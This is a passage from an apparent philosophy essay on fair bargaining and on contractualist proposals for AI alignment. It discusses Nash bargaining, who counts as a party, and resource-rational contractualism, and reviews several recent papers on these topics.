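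Harsanyi thought that absolute priority for the worst off would have extreme results and might even start a civil war. Fleurbaey and colleagues reply that economists have often used the rule to design taxes without extreme results, because very high taxes would discourage the rich from earning the money that pays for transfers. They add that other policies could still produce such results. A drafter who rejects power as the basis for the terms still has to choose between such different positions.

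### Who receives a weight

Someone has to list the parties before anyone can calculate weights. Large and Small take part in the bargaining, but a third state that the system will also affect may not, and farm animals and people who will be born in 2100 do not. The theorems all start from a given list, so we can't use them to decide whom to include.

The list affects what the Pareto condition demands. Suppose a policy would make Large and Small each very slightly better off and cause great suffering to animals. If only the two states are on the list, an observer who respects their unanimous preference must favor the policy. If animals are on the list too, there is no unanimity and the observer is free to weigh the costs. Leaving a group out therefore does more than fail to protect it, because it can oblige the observer to approve of harming it. (The states may care about animals themselves,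 but then the animals' protection depends on how much they care.)

Gauthier accepted that a morality based on mutual benefit doesn't cover animals, the unborn or people with severe congenital disabilities. Levine, Chater and colleagues raise the same problem for their own theory. They ask whether children get a say when their parents decide who will pick them up, and whether other countries get a say when one country sets its carbon emissions. Because nobody has less bargaining power than an infant, they concede that concern for one's own infants probably has another source, such as the evolutionary advantage of caring for relatives. Lloyd responds in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism* that they understate how many ordinary moral judgments their theory struggles to explain, including judgments about animals and future generations.

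A guardian could bargain for those who can't, and the philosopher T. M. Scanlon has discussed trustees for animals in this role. But a trustee needs a disagreement point to bargain from. If that point is what the animals would get without any deal, their position is about as weak as it can be, and the trustee wins them very little. A drafter who chooses a more generous baseline has decided how much protection the animals deserve before the bargaining begins.

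Future people raise another difficulty, because today's decisions affect who will exist. If one policy leads to nine billion people in 2100 and another to a different six billion, there is no single list of parties who would have utilities under both policies. The drafter needs a view about how to compare populations of different sizes, and a bargain between existing states can't supply one.

The system itself might one day belong on the list. Bradley and Saad (2024), in *AI alignment vs AI ethical treatment*, argue that if we create AI systems that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid mistreating them while also keeping unaligned systems from threatening humanity. Giving such systems a weight would also create a new source of power, because if every copy counted, Large could shift the total in its favor by running more copies that shared its aims.

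### Contractualist proposals for aligning AI

Several recent proposals for AI alignment, which concerns the goals or values AI systems should follow, start from agreement instead of a weighted sum. "Contractualism" can mean any view that bases morality on agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* uses the word more narrowly for Scanlon's theory, on which an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Scanlon doesn't add up people's gains and losses, although any efficient outcome his principles selected from a convex feasible set would also maximize some weighted sum of utilities.

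Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling argue that instructions to follow human intentions, or to be helpful, honest and harmless, give too little guidance when an AI system affects many parties. They also think the usual justifications for such instructions are of the wrong kind. Gabriel (2025) summarized the proposal in a talk, *A Matter of Principle?*, saying that developers should align AI with principles that result from fair processes, which can be justified publicly and can vary with context.

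This means the drafter doesn't have to choose Small's weight directly, but must decide what makes a process fair. One vote per state and one vote per person are both recognizably fair, and choosing between them requires the kind of reason premise 4 describes. However, that reason can be about procedures, and people with different moral theories can share it.

*The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that builds on Gabriel's earlier work, argues for adding randomness to algorithmic decisions when some people have stronger claims than others. It applies the philosopher John Broome's idea that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength. Suppose Small's claim to the indivisible computing job is twice as strong as Large's. A lottery in proportion to their claims gives Small a two-in-three chance of getting the job, which makes the expected outcome (4, 4). The numbers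 1 and 2 are the odds in this lottery, not weights in a sum. The drafter still has to explain why Small's claim is twice as strong.

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI systems approximate the agreements rational parties would reach. Working out an ideal agreement every time would take too many resources, so the system chooses among shortcuts, such as following a rule or simulating a negotiation. In one formal version, the ideal is the Nash solution, and the system picks the method with the highest expected product of gains after subtracting a penalty for the resources it uses.

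They tested the idea on language models with 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a colleague's protected file when the colleague can't be reached. In half of the cases, breaking a familiar rule would benefit everyone concerned. Models told to follow rules often got these wrong, while models told to simulate a bargain were almost always right but wrote the longest answers. Models told to start by choosing a method fell in between. The researchers wrote the correct answers themselves from the contractualist ideal, so the test measures how well models apply that ideal, not whether the ideal is right.

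One shortcut is to maximize a weighted sum of welfare with weights fixed in advance, and the paper suggests equal weights as a reasonable default. This works well in the quarter-disc with a disagreement point of (3.5, 0). The ideal there is (8, 6), where the product of the gains is 27, and equal weights lead to (7.07, 7.07), where it is about 25.3. In the triangle, however, equal weights lead to (12, 0). Small gains nothing, so the product is zero, the lowest value that any acceptable deal could have. The default and the ideal are different principles, so a system that switches between them to save computing time also switches between views about what Small is owed.

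The cost term also creates a problem with units. Measuring Small's utility in units half the size doubles the product of the gains but leaves the computing cost the same. The system would then have reason to deliberate longer, although nothing about the case has changed. Nash's solution by itself doesn't depend on the units, but subtracting a cost from the product makes the result depend on them.

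The larger question is what the parties would get without cooperating. Levine, Franklin and colleagues present contractualism as a way to avoid domination, in which one party imposes its views on the rest, and they exclude agreements obtained by deception, manipulation or coercion. That would rule out jamming, but Large could still do well alone, and Levine, Chater and colleagues state that under the Nash solution a party with poor outside options gets less. They also acknowledge that many people think those with little or no bargaining power still have basic rights.

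In *Justice, egocentrism, and resource-rational contractualism*, Mullen and Bauman (2026) object that a full theory of moral thinking would have to address whether existing distributions of resources and power are just, as well as what people would agree to given their alternatives. They also cite evidence that negotiators overrate the fairness of their own positions and misjudge the other side's, which makes simulated bargains less reliable. In *The missing moral content in contractarian models*, Rompikuntla and Shivnekar argue that resource-rational contractualism confuses contractarianism, in which self-interested parties strike a deal, with contractualism, in which they must justify themselves to one another. They argue that explaining judgments about unequal parties requires principles of fairness that go beyond strategic self-interest.

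An AI designer's choice between contractarianism and contractualism affects what Small gets. A contractarian system would simulate the bargain from (3.5, 0) and arrive at (8, 6). A contractualist system would first check whether Large could justify that starting point to Small, and might well start from (0, 0) instead and arrive at (7.07, 7.07). Levine, Franklin and colleagues leave room for both approaches, since they mention, as an alternative goal, principles that nobody could reasonably reject.

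Other proposals give up on a single set of principles. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and Franklin, in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, want AI systems to follow standards suited to their social roles and negotiated by all relevant stakeholders. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy and polychrome quilt* treats lasting disagreement as normal and describes alignment as managing conflict instead of reaching moral unity. Under its proposal, communities would adapt AI systems to their own norms, with several overlapping authorities governing them.

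This approach comes closest to avoiding the argument's conclusion, because Large and Small could each run the system by their own standards without ever agreeing on a common ranking. But when both want the same machine on the same night, some authority has to decide whose standards apply, and Small will want to know how that authority was chosen.
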